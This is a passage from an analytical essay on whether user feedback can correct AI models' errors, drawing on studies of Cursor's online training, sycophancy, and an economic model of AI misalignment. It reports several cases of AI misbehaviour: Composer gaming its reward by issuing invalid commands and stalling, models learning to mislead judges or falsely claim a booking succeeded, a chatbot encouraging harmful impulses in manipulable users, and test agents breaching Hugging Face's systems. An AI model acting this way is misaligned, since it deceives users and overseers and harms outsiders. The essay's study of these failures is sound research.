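| Same request repeated without comment | WildChat | 4.77% of user messages |
| New attempt with a correction, clarification or other feedback | WildChat | 26.51% of user messages |
| Any feedback in a reply | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 77 of 223 conversations (35%) |

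If 1.2 billion users each sent ten messages a week and gave feedback at the WildChat rate, the developer would receive about 3.2 billion corrections or clarifications, more than 2,000 times the assumed number of ratings. WildChat users got free access in exchange for sharing their conversations, so their habits may not be typical.

Almost all of this feedback is negative. Only nine of the 101 instances that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found were positive. They explain that correcting a model can help the user get a better answer, while thanking it has little practical use.

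The rates also depend on who does the counting and what they count as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, marked every user message in 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second user messages. Jin and colleagues found praise, feedback or a repeated request in only about 45% of all follow-up messages. Automatic detection is also unreliable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' method flagged 134 passages as feedback, of which 58 matched the human annotations, although the researchers consider many of the mismatches debatable.

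Implicit signals are the most plentiful, because software can record one every time a user sees an output. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Tab does not show a suggestion for every request, but the programmer accepts or rejects each one it shows.

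### Where learning from use has worked

Cursor trains Tab on those decisions. In a simplified version of its method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's training favours showing a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. The company deploys a new version, watches how users respond and trains again, and each cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

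Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. For example, if users accepted 25 of the earlier model's 100 suggestions, they would accept about 25 of the new model's 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In tests comparing versions on real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The gains are modest, and Cursor published both reports itself.

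The signals were free, but using them still took skilled staff. At first, Cursor discarded cases in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because these were never penalised. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since the reward did not penalise code it hadn't written. Engineers found both problems and changed the training.

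Meta experimented with a much rarer signal, the heart reaction. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart, then trained a chatbot on a mixture of that reward and two others, for helpfulness and safety. Giving the heart reward a small weight raised the rate of reactions by 9.7% in a live test, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. One round of training took 256 chips one to two days. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost $15,000 to $31,000, much less than a million paid labels.

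The larger gain came with lower scores for helpfulness and safety. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and too much weight on the heart reward produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The experiment shows that developers can increase a sparse signal by training on it, but not that the answers improved.

Other researchers have trained on users' written replies. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used 14,000 WildChat conversations and no paid labels. Their method works as follows:

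1. Take a request, the model's answer and the user's next message.
2. Calculate how likely the model in training is to produce each word of that answer from the request alone.
3. Calculate the same probabilities again, after also showing the model the user's next message.
4. Train the model to use words that became more likely and avoid those that became less likely.

The score for each word is the logarithm of the ratio of its second probability to its first. If a user asks for a yes or no and complains about getting a full sentence, the extra words become less likely. A word whose probability falls from 50% to 10% gets a score of log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6.

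A model with 8 billion parameters improved on all five measures. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. A 4-billion-parameter model gained more on AlpacaEval 2.0 (37.9% to 46.1%), but its score on a set of hard prompts that included mathematics and coding fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. The conversations yielded about 50,000 replies, so at $1 per label even these small gains would have cost about $50,000.

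Jin and colleagues also report improvements, but their most striking results do not come from real users' corrections. They got their best AlpacaEval score, 77.9%, by having a reward model rank answers according to a summary of each user's preferences. In a separate test, training on corrections from simulated users raised average accuracy on reasoning problems from 26.5% to 31.8%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' trained models won 69–81.5% of comparisons, but only against models that had received no post-training.

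Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had criticised, then trained other models on the rewrites. Using the content of the complaints helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. In one comparison, the stronger model wrote one answer after seeing the complaint and another from scratch. A reward model that could also see the complaint scored the first answer higher only 48% of the time. A complaint about an old model may therefore add little once a better model is available, which is further evidence that this kind of data loses value quickly.

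The evidence of success is strongest for code, where Cursor had a very large number of signals, each reflecting a clear decision. The evidence from conversations supports the more limited claim that free replies contain information worth using.

### The six premises

Showing that user signals can improve a model is easier than showing that users will correct its important errors cheaply. The second claim needs six premises:

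1. **Users notice errors.** An error that nobody notices produces no complaint, and may even earn a good rating.
2. **Their approval tracks quality.** If people prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, training on their approval will make the model worse as its ratings rise.
3. **Those who respond are representative and honest.** Otherwise the developer will fit the model to an unusual minority, or to people who want to manipulate it.
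4. **Responding is worth their while, or automatic.** A user who has already found the right answer elsewhere gains little from reporting the wrong one.
5. **The harm falls on users, so the developer loses custom by ignoring it.** A developer may know about an error and still not fix it if its customers do not mind.
6. **Losses before the fix are small and reversible.** Learning from use means that some people meet the error before the developer corrects it.

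The first four determine whether the developer receives accurate information, the fifth whether it has a commercial reason to act, and the sixth whether it is acceptable to wait for users to find errors. If one fails, user signals may still be useful, but the developer or someone else has to pay to supply what is missing.

### Code completion and long-term medical advice

Ordinary code completion meets all six premises reasonably well. Programmers see each suggestion where they will use it, and a wrong one often fails as soon as they run the program. Every user who sees a suggestion provides a signal without extra effort, so the data do not come only from people who like giving feedback. Poor suggestions waste the programmer's own time, and a dissatisfied programmer can switch to another editor.

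Approval is the least secure of the six here. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, optimising its Copilot tool mainly for acceptance risked favouring many short, simple suggestions. GitHub began measuring how much of the accepted text programmers kept, which is a better sign of quality and just as cheap to record.

The losses before a fix are also small. If a fault affected one in 10,000 of Tab's 400 million daily requests and Cursor corrected it in a single two-hour cycle, users would see about 3,300 bad suggestions. If each took ten seconds to dismiss, users would lose about nine hours in total, worth roughly $460 at $50 an hour. This estimate doesn't apply to a hidden security flaw, which the programmer may not notice and which may harm other people.

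Few of the argument's premises hold for long-term medical advice. A chatbot might recommend a diet that slightly raises the risk of heart disease after ten years. A user cannot detect the error by reading the answer, and is likely to approve of it if it is clear and reassuring. Those who follow the diet longest may be the most satisfied until they become ill. By then they have little reason to return and rate an old conversation, even if they suspect the diet contributed.

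The harm does fall largely on the user, which is part of the fifth premise. But the developer loses no customers if users never connect the illness with the advice. If a million people started the diet each year, ten million would have started it before the first effects appeared. If it caused one extra heart attack for every 10,000 of them, about 1,000 would eventually have a heart attack because of it, and no later version of the model could undo that. Finding the error in time would require paying medical experts to check the advice before people follow it.

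## When users miss errors, prefer them or report them selectively

User correction requires the developer to learn about errors from users, who must notice the errors, dislike them and report them without much distortion. These are the first three of the six premises, and each fails in some common uses of a model.

### Whether users notice errors

People often ask a model about things they do not know, so they are worst at detecting errors where they most want help. For example, tenants who understand eviction law have little reason to ask a chatbot about it, so those who ask are mostly people who cannot easily tell whether the answer is right.

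In an invented example, users ask 1,000 questions, half about subjects they know well and half about subjects they don't. The model gets 10 of the first 500 wrong and 100 of the second 500. Users notice 9 of the 10 errors on familiar subjects but only 10 of the 100 on unfamiliar ones. The developer could hear about at most 19 of the 110 errors, and the complaints would suggest that the model is about equally reliable on both kinds of question.

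In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured how well people find real errors. They ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that uses a web browser and shows its steps to the user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task were wrong. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

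In the second study, participants judged finished work using one of three summaries. When the agent's answer was wrong, they judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

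The third study compared the ordinary display with a new one that linked the checklist to the agent's steps. Participants who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the published averages imply that this gain came entirely from a drop in false alarms, from two to none. With each display, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers. They were more confident when accepting them with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

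With so few participants, the true effects of the new display could be much larger or smaller. The researchers also chose tasks that could not be judged from a single screenshot, so people would probably miss fewer errors in simpler work. But participants knew their job was to judge each answer, had about five minutes to do it, and could search the web themselves. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

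### Whether training makes errors harder to notice

A model that learns from human approval might also learn to hide its errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happened under ordinary training. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained for the task and one on general preferences. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers in three minutes each, and ten students to judge the programs in ten minutes each.

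| Task | Wrong outputs people accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' outputs after training, although the outputs were hardly more accurate. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people ran.

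Later work has made these numbers much less persuasive. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the code cut each story so severely that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was not given the story. On those questions, the model could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so the model could raise its score only by sounding convincing.

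Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, but supplied the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original set-up had produced no improvement. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model's limited view followed earlier research, in which human judges had not seen the whole story either.

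The figures in the table are therefore a poor estimate of what RLHF normally does. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback rewards a model for misleading people, and they say this has happened in products that learned from users. The flawed set-up also resembles one real situation, where a user asks about something they cannot check and the model does not know the answer either.

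### When a few observant users are enough

A developer can learn about an error even if most users miss it. In a service with a billion users, a few experts may see the same wrong answer and report it. This is the best reply to the evidence on missed errors, and it works well when a complaint is easy to confirm.

User complaints are less useful when many of them are mistaken. Suppose 1,000 people receive the same answer about a tax rule. If the answer is wrong, 20 of them know enough to complain. If it is right, 30 complain because they dislike it or have misunderstood the rule. The complaints are a useful lead, but the developer cannot tell from their number whether the answer is wrong, so it has to pay someone who knows tax law to check. At the rates assumed earlier, one expert check might cost $37.50 and could correct the answer for every later user.

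The first premise therefore holds when using an output soon exposes its faults, as when a program crashes, but not for plausible claims that users have no practical way to test. It may also become less true as models improve, because a developer that relies on complaints will fix the visible errors first and leave the ones nobody complains about.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Users may also approve of an answer because of its faults. One such fault is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The best-known case is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025.

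OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In training it, the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift, but does not say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

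User approval misled OpenAI again when it decided whether to release the update. Its automatic tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. If training for approval causes a fault, a trial that measures approval is unlikely to catch it.

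OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on a Friday and decided by Sunday to act on the problems it had seen. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the withdrawal.

User correction arguably worked here, since user feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored that weekend, but the fault was blatant. A model that was only slightly too flattering might have kept its good ratings for months. In the passage of its first post reproduced on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI says it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a comment reproduced in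 *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

### Whether people prefer flattering models

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether people generally rate flattery highly, which one product failure does not show. They ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute in which most online readers had judged one person to be in the wrong. They then saw a reply that either took this person's side or did not, and answered as if they were that person. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

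| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. A developer comparing the two versions by ratings or return visits would choose the one that made people less willing to apologise. The paper as published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 participants and reports that a single interaction changed people's judgments.

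The senior author, Dan Jurafsky, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them. If he is right, warning people about flattery may not make their ratings much more reliable.

A 9% difference is modest, and personal conflicts are an unusually hard test because they have no agreed right answer and most people want to hear that they behaved well. A programmer whose code has just failed has much less reason to reward praise. Each participant also saw only one version, so the experiments do not show which version people would choose after reading both.

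Evidence from factual questions is mixed. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added a user's mistaken belief to questions with known answers. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The corrections scored higher on average for most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher for 30–40%. A model trained with these reward models would therefore learn to endorse a considerable minority of mistakes.

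### Targeting the users who can be manipulated

Average approval can also conceal harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models that simulated users. In one setting, the simulated users told a therapy chatbot about harmful impulses, such as a wish to return to drugs, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging these impulses.

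The trained model learned to identify these users from clues in their earlier messages. Even when they made up only 2% of users, it encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else suitable advice. If approval among that 2% rose from 40% to 90%, overall approval would rise by one percentage point, which would look like a small, welcome improvement.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book travel with a tool that failed. Users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of travelling. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, and standard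 tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

These results show what training can produce if such users exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable and tested no real people. They describe the feedback in one of their other settings as unrealistic. Still, the danger identified in the experiment is greater with users than with paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, but a conversation can contain a great deal of information about the user.

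User approval is a reasonable guide to quality when users can test an output and have no stake in being told that they are right. The second condition is least likely to hold for personal advice, contested beliefs and actions that the user cannot see.

### Who responds

Even if every user judged answers perfectly, the ratings could still mislead, because few people leave one. Let f be the share of answers that fail, d the share of dissatisfied users who respond, and g the share of satisfied users who respond. Then:

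share of ratings that are negative = f·d / (f·d + (1 − f)·g)

Suppose a model fails 30% of its users. Satisfied users rate an answer 2% of the time and dissatisfied ones 0.5%, perhaps because the dissatisfied have already gone elsewhere. Out of 100,000 answers, the 30,000 failures produce 150 negative ratings and the 70,000 successes produce 1,400 positive ones. About 10% of the ratings are negative, so the model appears to fail a third as often as it does. If the two response rates were reversed, 63% of the ratings would be negative.

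These response rates are assumptions, and the bias can favor either praise or criticism. Meta's heart reactions can only record praise, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that feedback in written replies was almost entirely critical. A developer could therefore get opposite impressions of the same model from reactions and written replies.

Ratings that misstate how often each version fails can still rank two versions correctly if response rates stay the same, but a new version can change who responds. In the next table, satisfied users respond 2% of the time for every version. The third version fails as often as the first, but it is so pleasant that half of the dissatisfied users who would have complained do not.

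| Version | Answers that fail | Dissatisfied users who respond | Ratings that are negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 30% | 0.5% | 9.7% |
| More accurate | 20% | 0.5% | 5.9% |
| More pleasant | 30% | 0.25% | 5.1% |

A developer that relied on ratings would release the more pleasant version, which is no better than the current one, and reject the version with fewer failures.

Unequal response rates can also make a minority preference look like the majority preference. Suppose 10% of users want long answers and 5% of them leave ratings, while 90% want short answers and 0.5% of them leave ratings. About 53% of the ratings will then favour long answers.

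Some feedback is deliberately false. Williams and colleagues note that people may rate answers strategically to encourage harmful behaviour. Scarce ratings make this easier, because a coordinated group only has to outnumber the people who rate answers on the same subject, not all of a product's users. If a subject attracts 500 honest ratings a week, 500 false ones would match them, yet make up only 0.04% of the 1.2 million weekly ratings assumed earlier. A developer can limit the weight of each account and look for unusual patterns, but sincere users with unusual views may look much like a coordinated group. To tell them apart, the developer needs some judgments from people it trusts.

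Automatic signals such as Cursor's avoid much of the problem of unequal response rates, but people who stop using the product produce no signals, and heavy users produce more than others. The third premise is therefore reasonable for automatic signals from a stable group of users, but not for voluntary ratings unless the developer knows who is responding.

### Why more ratings do not cure the problem

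*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in PRISM, a collection of rated conversations, received ratings across the entire scale. If these inconsistencies are unrelated to what the developer wants to measure, they will average out with enough ratings.

The typical random error in a percentage p, estimated from n ratings, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the current version in the table, where 9.7% of ratings are negative, this error is three percentage points with 100 ratings and 0.03 points with a million. More ratings therefore make the developer more confident in an estimate that stays about 20 points below the true failure rate of 30%. A random sample of 100 answers, each judged correctly, would typically give an estimate within five points of the true rate.

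Training makes a systematic error worse, because the model learns it and then acts on it. In the theory that Shapira and colleagues develop, training raises the probability of each answer according to its reward. Consider a simplified version in which all answers that agree with a user's mistake have one reward and all that correct it have another. If a share w of people prefer the agreeing answer, the model's odds of agreeing change as follows:

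new odds = old odds × (w / (1 − w))^h

h measures how hard the developer trains the model to earn reward. The fraction w/(1 − w) comes from the usual formula for fitting a reward model to people's choices. The table assumes that the model agreed with 20% of mistakes before training and that h is 10.

| People who prefer the agreeing answer | Mistakes the trained model agrees with |
|---|---|
| 45% | 3% |
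| 50% | 20% |
| 52% | 36% |
| 55% | 65% |
| 60% | 94% |

A preference of 55% to 45% is barely noticeable in any one rating, but it more than triples the rate of agreement. The same amplification helps when people slightly prefer to be corrected. More ratings would let the developer estimate w more precisely, but they would not move it from 55% to 45%. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data, so a shortage of ratings cannot explain their result. They also assume idealised training, and real models will not follow the formula exactly. But in their tests, choosing the highest-scoring of many answers changed agreement in the predicted direction, increasing it on prompts where the reward models favoured it and reducing it on the others.

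Paid annotators and AI judges also have biases, and AI judges often share annotators' errors. Users are good judges of what they wanted, but their ratings may be worse in one respect. Someone who asks a question based on a false belief usually holds that belief, and so may prefer an answer that confirms it, whereas an independent annotator might not. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, but they have not tested this.

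### What better signals would cost

A developer can wait to ask users for a rating until they have had time to act on an answer. Someone who enjoyed hearing that a quarrel was not their fault may think differently a week later. Sending the request costs little, but fewer people will reply, and the developer has to wait. If 5% reply, collecting 1,000 delayed ratings means asking 20,000 people. If each spends ten seconds reading the request, the total is about 56 hours, worth about $2,800 at $50 an hour. A one-week delay would also slow down a system like Cursor's, which retrains its Tab model several times a day.

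Delayed ratings address only hasty judgment. Users who reply a week later are still self-selected, and they may never have discovered the error. People who took flattering advice may also defend it because they have already acted on it. A developer should therefore check that delayed ratings agree with expert judgment better than immediate ratings do before paying for many of them.

Expert audits of randomly chosen answers can find errors that users miss, and they do not depend on which users choose to give feedback. At $37.50 per answer, auditing 1,000 answers costs $37,500. If 30% of answers fail, the audit's estimate will usually be within about three percentage points of the true rate. Repeating this every month for 20 subjects would cost $9 million a year. A company with a billion users could afford that, but a small developer probably could not.

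An audit of this size measures common failures well, but it would almost certainly miss the one-in-a-million faults that users can report. It is also hard to use the audit to correct the ratings, because only one or two of its roughly 300 failed answers would have a user rating if dissatisfied users respond 0.5% of the time. The developer does better to use the audit to measure quality and user reports to decide where else to look.

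Experts can be wrong as well, and their warnings help only if the company acts on them. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update even though some of its testers thought it felt wrong. It has since said that it will block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, but this means it must sometimes delay a version that its customers like.

Another approach is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever a model agrees with a user's false belief, set just high enough to stop training from increasing that behaviour. The penalty takes little compute, but the developer needs a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them. Because soft endorsement is hard to distinguish from neutrality and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, someone has to check the detector regularly.

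Finally, a developer can use outcomes instead of approval. In the booking experiment, checking the reservation system would have exposed the lie, no matter how satisfied the user was. Cursor can see whether code stays in a project, and the developer of a customer-service model can see whether a customer has to ask for the same refund again. Such records cost very little when the software already keeps them. Otherwise the developer has to connect its product to other systems, get permission to use their data and separate the model's effect from other influences on the result.

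Models can exploit outcome measures too, as Composer did when it avoided penalties by putting off risky edits. Outcomes may also come too late to be useful. A failed refund shows up within days, but a mistake in a tax return may not show up until an audit years later, when the model that made it is no longer in use.

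## When harm falls on others, comes late or cannot be undone

A user may notice an error, dislike it and be able to describe it accurately, yet have no reason to report it to the developer. The developer may have no reason to fix an error even after hearing about it. Until the error is fixed, more people encounter it. The last three of the six premises deal with these problems.

### Why users report too little

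Reporting an error takes one person's time, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Let c be the cost of a report to the user who makes it, v the gain to each user if the developer fixes the error, N the number of users affected, and π the chance that one more report brings about the fix. A user who considers only their own interest will report if:

π × v > c

For users as a group, the report is worth making if:

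N × π × v > c

Suppose reporting a fault takes a user one minute, worth $0.83 at $50 an hour, and fixing it would save each of a million users a minute. If one more report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing about the fix, the user gives up $0.83 worth of time for an expected gain of less than a tenth of a cent, although the report's expected value to all users together is $833. Economists call the fix a public good because people benefit from it whether or not they helped to bring it about, so too few of them help.

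Making reports quicker does not solve the problem, because even a two-second click costs about three cents of the user's time, more than 30 times the user's own expected gain. Most people who click therefore have some other reason, such as annoyance or gratitude, which helps explain why they are not representative of users as a whole. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It also cites earlier evidence that asking for ratings often makes users less satisfied.

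Users have a reason to type corrections into the conversation only until they get a good enough answer or give up. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people give chatbots so little useful feedback, notes that short comments and ratings also tend to be a crude "accept" or "reject", so developers learn little from them about what went wrong.

A developer could pay users to report errors, but it would then have to check the reports. If one in ten reports about a specialist subject is correct and each expert check costs $37.50, the developer spends $375 on checks for every confirmed error, in addition to what it pays the user.

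The best reply is that users do no extra work to give implicit signals, so c is zero and the inequality no longer matters. Search engines and recommendation systems have learned from such signals, mostly clicks, for years. Chatbots offer fewer clicks, so *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* examines what else people do while reading answers.

Implicit signals record what people do, though, so the developer has to guess what they think. Someone who spends three minutes on an answer may be fascinated or confused, and someone who closes the window may have finished or given up. The same study found that behaviour varies greatly between users and depends heavily on the length of the answer, so a developer that rewarded reading time could easily end up with a model that writes longer answers. Unless the signal is itself a decision, as when a programmer accepts a line of code, the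 developer still needs someone's judgment to interpret the data, however much there is.

### When the user gains and an outsider loses

A developer that loses customers over an error has a commercial reason to fix it. The reason weakens when the person harmed is not a customer. Let φ be the share of the harm that comes back to the developer through lost sales, damaged reputation or legal claims. It gains from fixing the fault if:

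φ × harm > cost of the fix

Suppose landlords use a model to screen 1,000 applicants, and it wrongly rejects 50 of them. Each of the 50 loses $500 in fees and time spent looking for another flat, which adds up to $25,000. The landlords still find tenants, so they lose nothing and may rate the tool highly. The rejected applicants may not know that a model was involved, and they have no way to rate it. If φ is 2%, the developer would spend at most $500 to prevent the $25,000 loss.

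A 2026 case shows that harm can fall on another company without affecting the developer's customers. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July, and that OpenAI said none of its own customer data, products or services were affected. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that Hugging Face publicly warned of a breach the week before OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

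OpenAI's customers had no reason to complain. The victim issued the public warning, and it was a technology company with the ability to detect an intrusion, which a rejected tenant would lack. But OpenAI then promised stricter controls on its tests, so a developer can have reasons to respond even when its customers are unharmed. Publicity is one such reason, but only for harms that somebody discovers and traces to the developer.

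Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, draws a similar distinction between product accidents, which hurt a firm's customers, and non-product accidents, which hurt other people. Customers who fear a product accident can buy from another firm, which adds to the pressure from liability. People who aren't customers can't apply that pressure. User correction therefore works worst for non-product accidents, which are also the accidents a developer would do least to prevent without outside pressure.

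### How much harm occurs before a fix

Even when users are the ones harmed and do report it, some of them have to suffer the error first. Suppose a developer acts after it receives a certain number of reports. If each harmful event has a 1% chance of producing a report, ten reports take an average of 1,000 events (10 divided by 0.01). More events occur while the developer repairs the fault. Multiplying the total by the average loss gives:

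expected harm before a fix = loss per event × (reports needed / reporting rate + events per day × days to repair)

With a loss of $50 per event, ten reports needed, a 1% reporting rate, 100 events a day and seven days to repair, this is:

$50 × (10 / 0.01 + 100 × 7) = $50 × 1,700 = $85,000

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Events before the fix | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
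| None | 1,700 | $85,000 |
| Reporting rate of 3% | 1,033 | $52,000 |
| Reporting rate of 0.1% | 10,700 | $535,000 |
| One report is enough | 800 | $40,000 |
| Repair takes one day | 1,100 | $55,000 |
| Harm becomes visible only after a year | 38,200 | $1.91 million |

Ten reports require about 1,000 events, and so about 1,000 people harmed, however many people use the product. A popular product reaches that number sooner. Having more users increases the total harm only because more people are harmed while the problem is being repaired and during any delay before the harm becomes visible.

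That delay explains the last row. If people cannot see the harm for a year, another 36,500 events occur before the developer can receive the reports it needs. Responding faster to complaints then does little to reduce the total harm. Cutting the repair time from seven days to one would reduce it by less than 2%.

A developer can reduce the cost of slow harms by first releasing the product to a small group and following up with everyone in it, as in a medical trial. Suppose it starts with 1% of its users, so there is one event a day instead of 100, and it learns of every event once the harm is visible. It then needs only ten events to get ten reports, and 372 more events occur during the year's delay and the week of repair. Total harm falls from $1.91 million to $19,100, but the other 99% of users wait more than a year for the product. At $20 for each of 10,000 people, following up would add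 $200,000, which is still much less than the harm it prevents.

Developers can also pay people to look for faults before release. Suppose reviewers charge $1 per output and always recognise the fault in the first row. If it affects one output in 10,000, they would need an average of 10,000 checks to find it, which would cost $10,000. At one in a million, the search would cost $1 million, more than the $85,000 of harm users would bear if the developer waited for them to find the fault. The two costs are equal at one in 85,000. But the developer pays the reviewers and doesn't bear the harm to users, so it may prefer to wait even when searching would cost much less overall.

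### When one event can be ruinous

The formula uses an average loss, which can obscure a small chance of disaster. Suppose each event in the original example usually costs $50 but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing $1 billion. The average loss per event is then $10,050, and the expected harm before a fix is about $17 million.

The developer is unlikely to learn this from its users. There is a 98.3% chance that none of the 1,700 events is disastrous, in which case the total harm is the same $85,000 as before. The chance that any of the first ten reports describes a billion-dollar loss is about 1 in 10,000. The fault would look minor, and the developer might reasonably give it low priority.

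If a disaster happens, somebody will certainly report it, and one report will be enough for the developer to act on, but it will come after the loss. Even shutting the system down immediately cannot prevent that first loss, and if the loss is a death, no later payment can reverse it. When a single event would be ruinous, the whole benefit of oversight therefore has to come from checks made beforehand.

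The argument for user correction is weakest in these cases. It depends on learning from many small mistakes, and repeated disasters would do too much harm to be an acceptable way for a developer to learn. Minor errors may offer some warning if they have the same cause as a disaster, but someone has to recognise the connection. In the example, all ten users would report a $50 problem.

### Whether firms would buy enough oversight

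If users cannot supply this correction, firms have to buy it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) reaches a more complicated conclusion than the one many people would expect, which is that firms will buy too little because others bear part of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements published the paper, which gives the author's own views.

In Pinter's economy, each firm owns AI capacity A, which an agent divides between useful work, a, and an unauthorised task, b. The owner cannot directly control the split. The unauthorised task earns the agent a proxy score, which measures apparent success. For example, a programming agent might spend computing power on passing a test without writing software that works. The agent tries to maximise:

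m × profit + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

Here ψ is the weight it puts on the proxy score, and b₀ determines how quickly extra diversion loses its appeal. The remaining term, m, is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after allowing for a loss common to all of them. The probability of that loss is:

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

X is total diversion by all agents, and ξ measures how dangerous each unit of diversion is. If the loss occurs, people keep only a share ρ of their income, so m = 1 − q + ρq.

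Diversion then has two opposing effects on the incentive to divert. When agents divert more capacity, firms have less use for workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable and discourages further diversion. But diversion also makes the common loss more likely, which encourages more diversion because it lowers expected profit without lowering the proxy score. In one of Pinter's examples, the same economy can settle with agents diverting either about 3% or about 87% of capacity, depending on what they expect one another to do.

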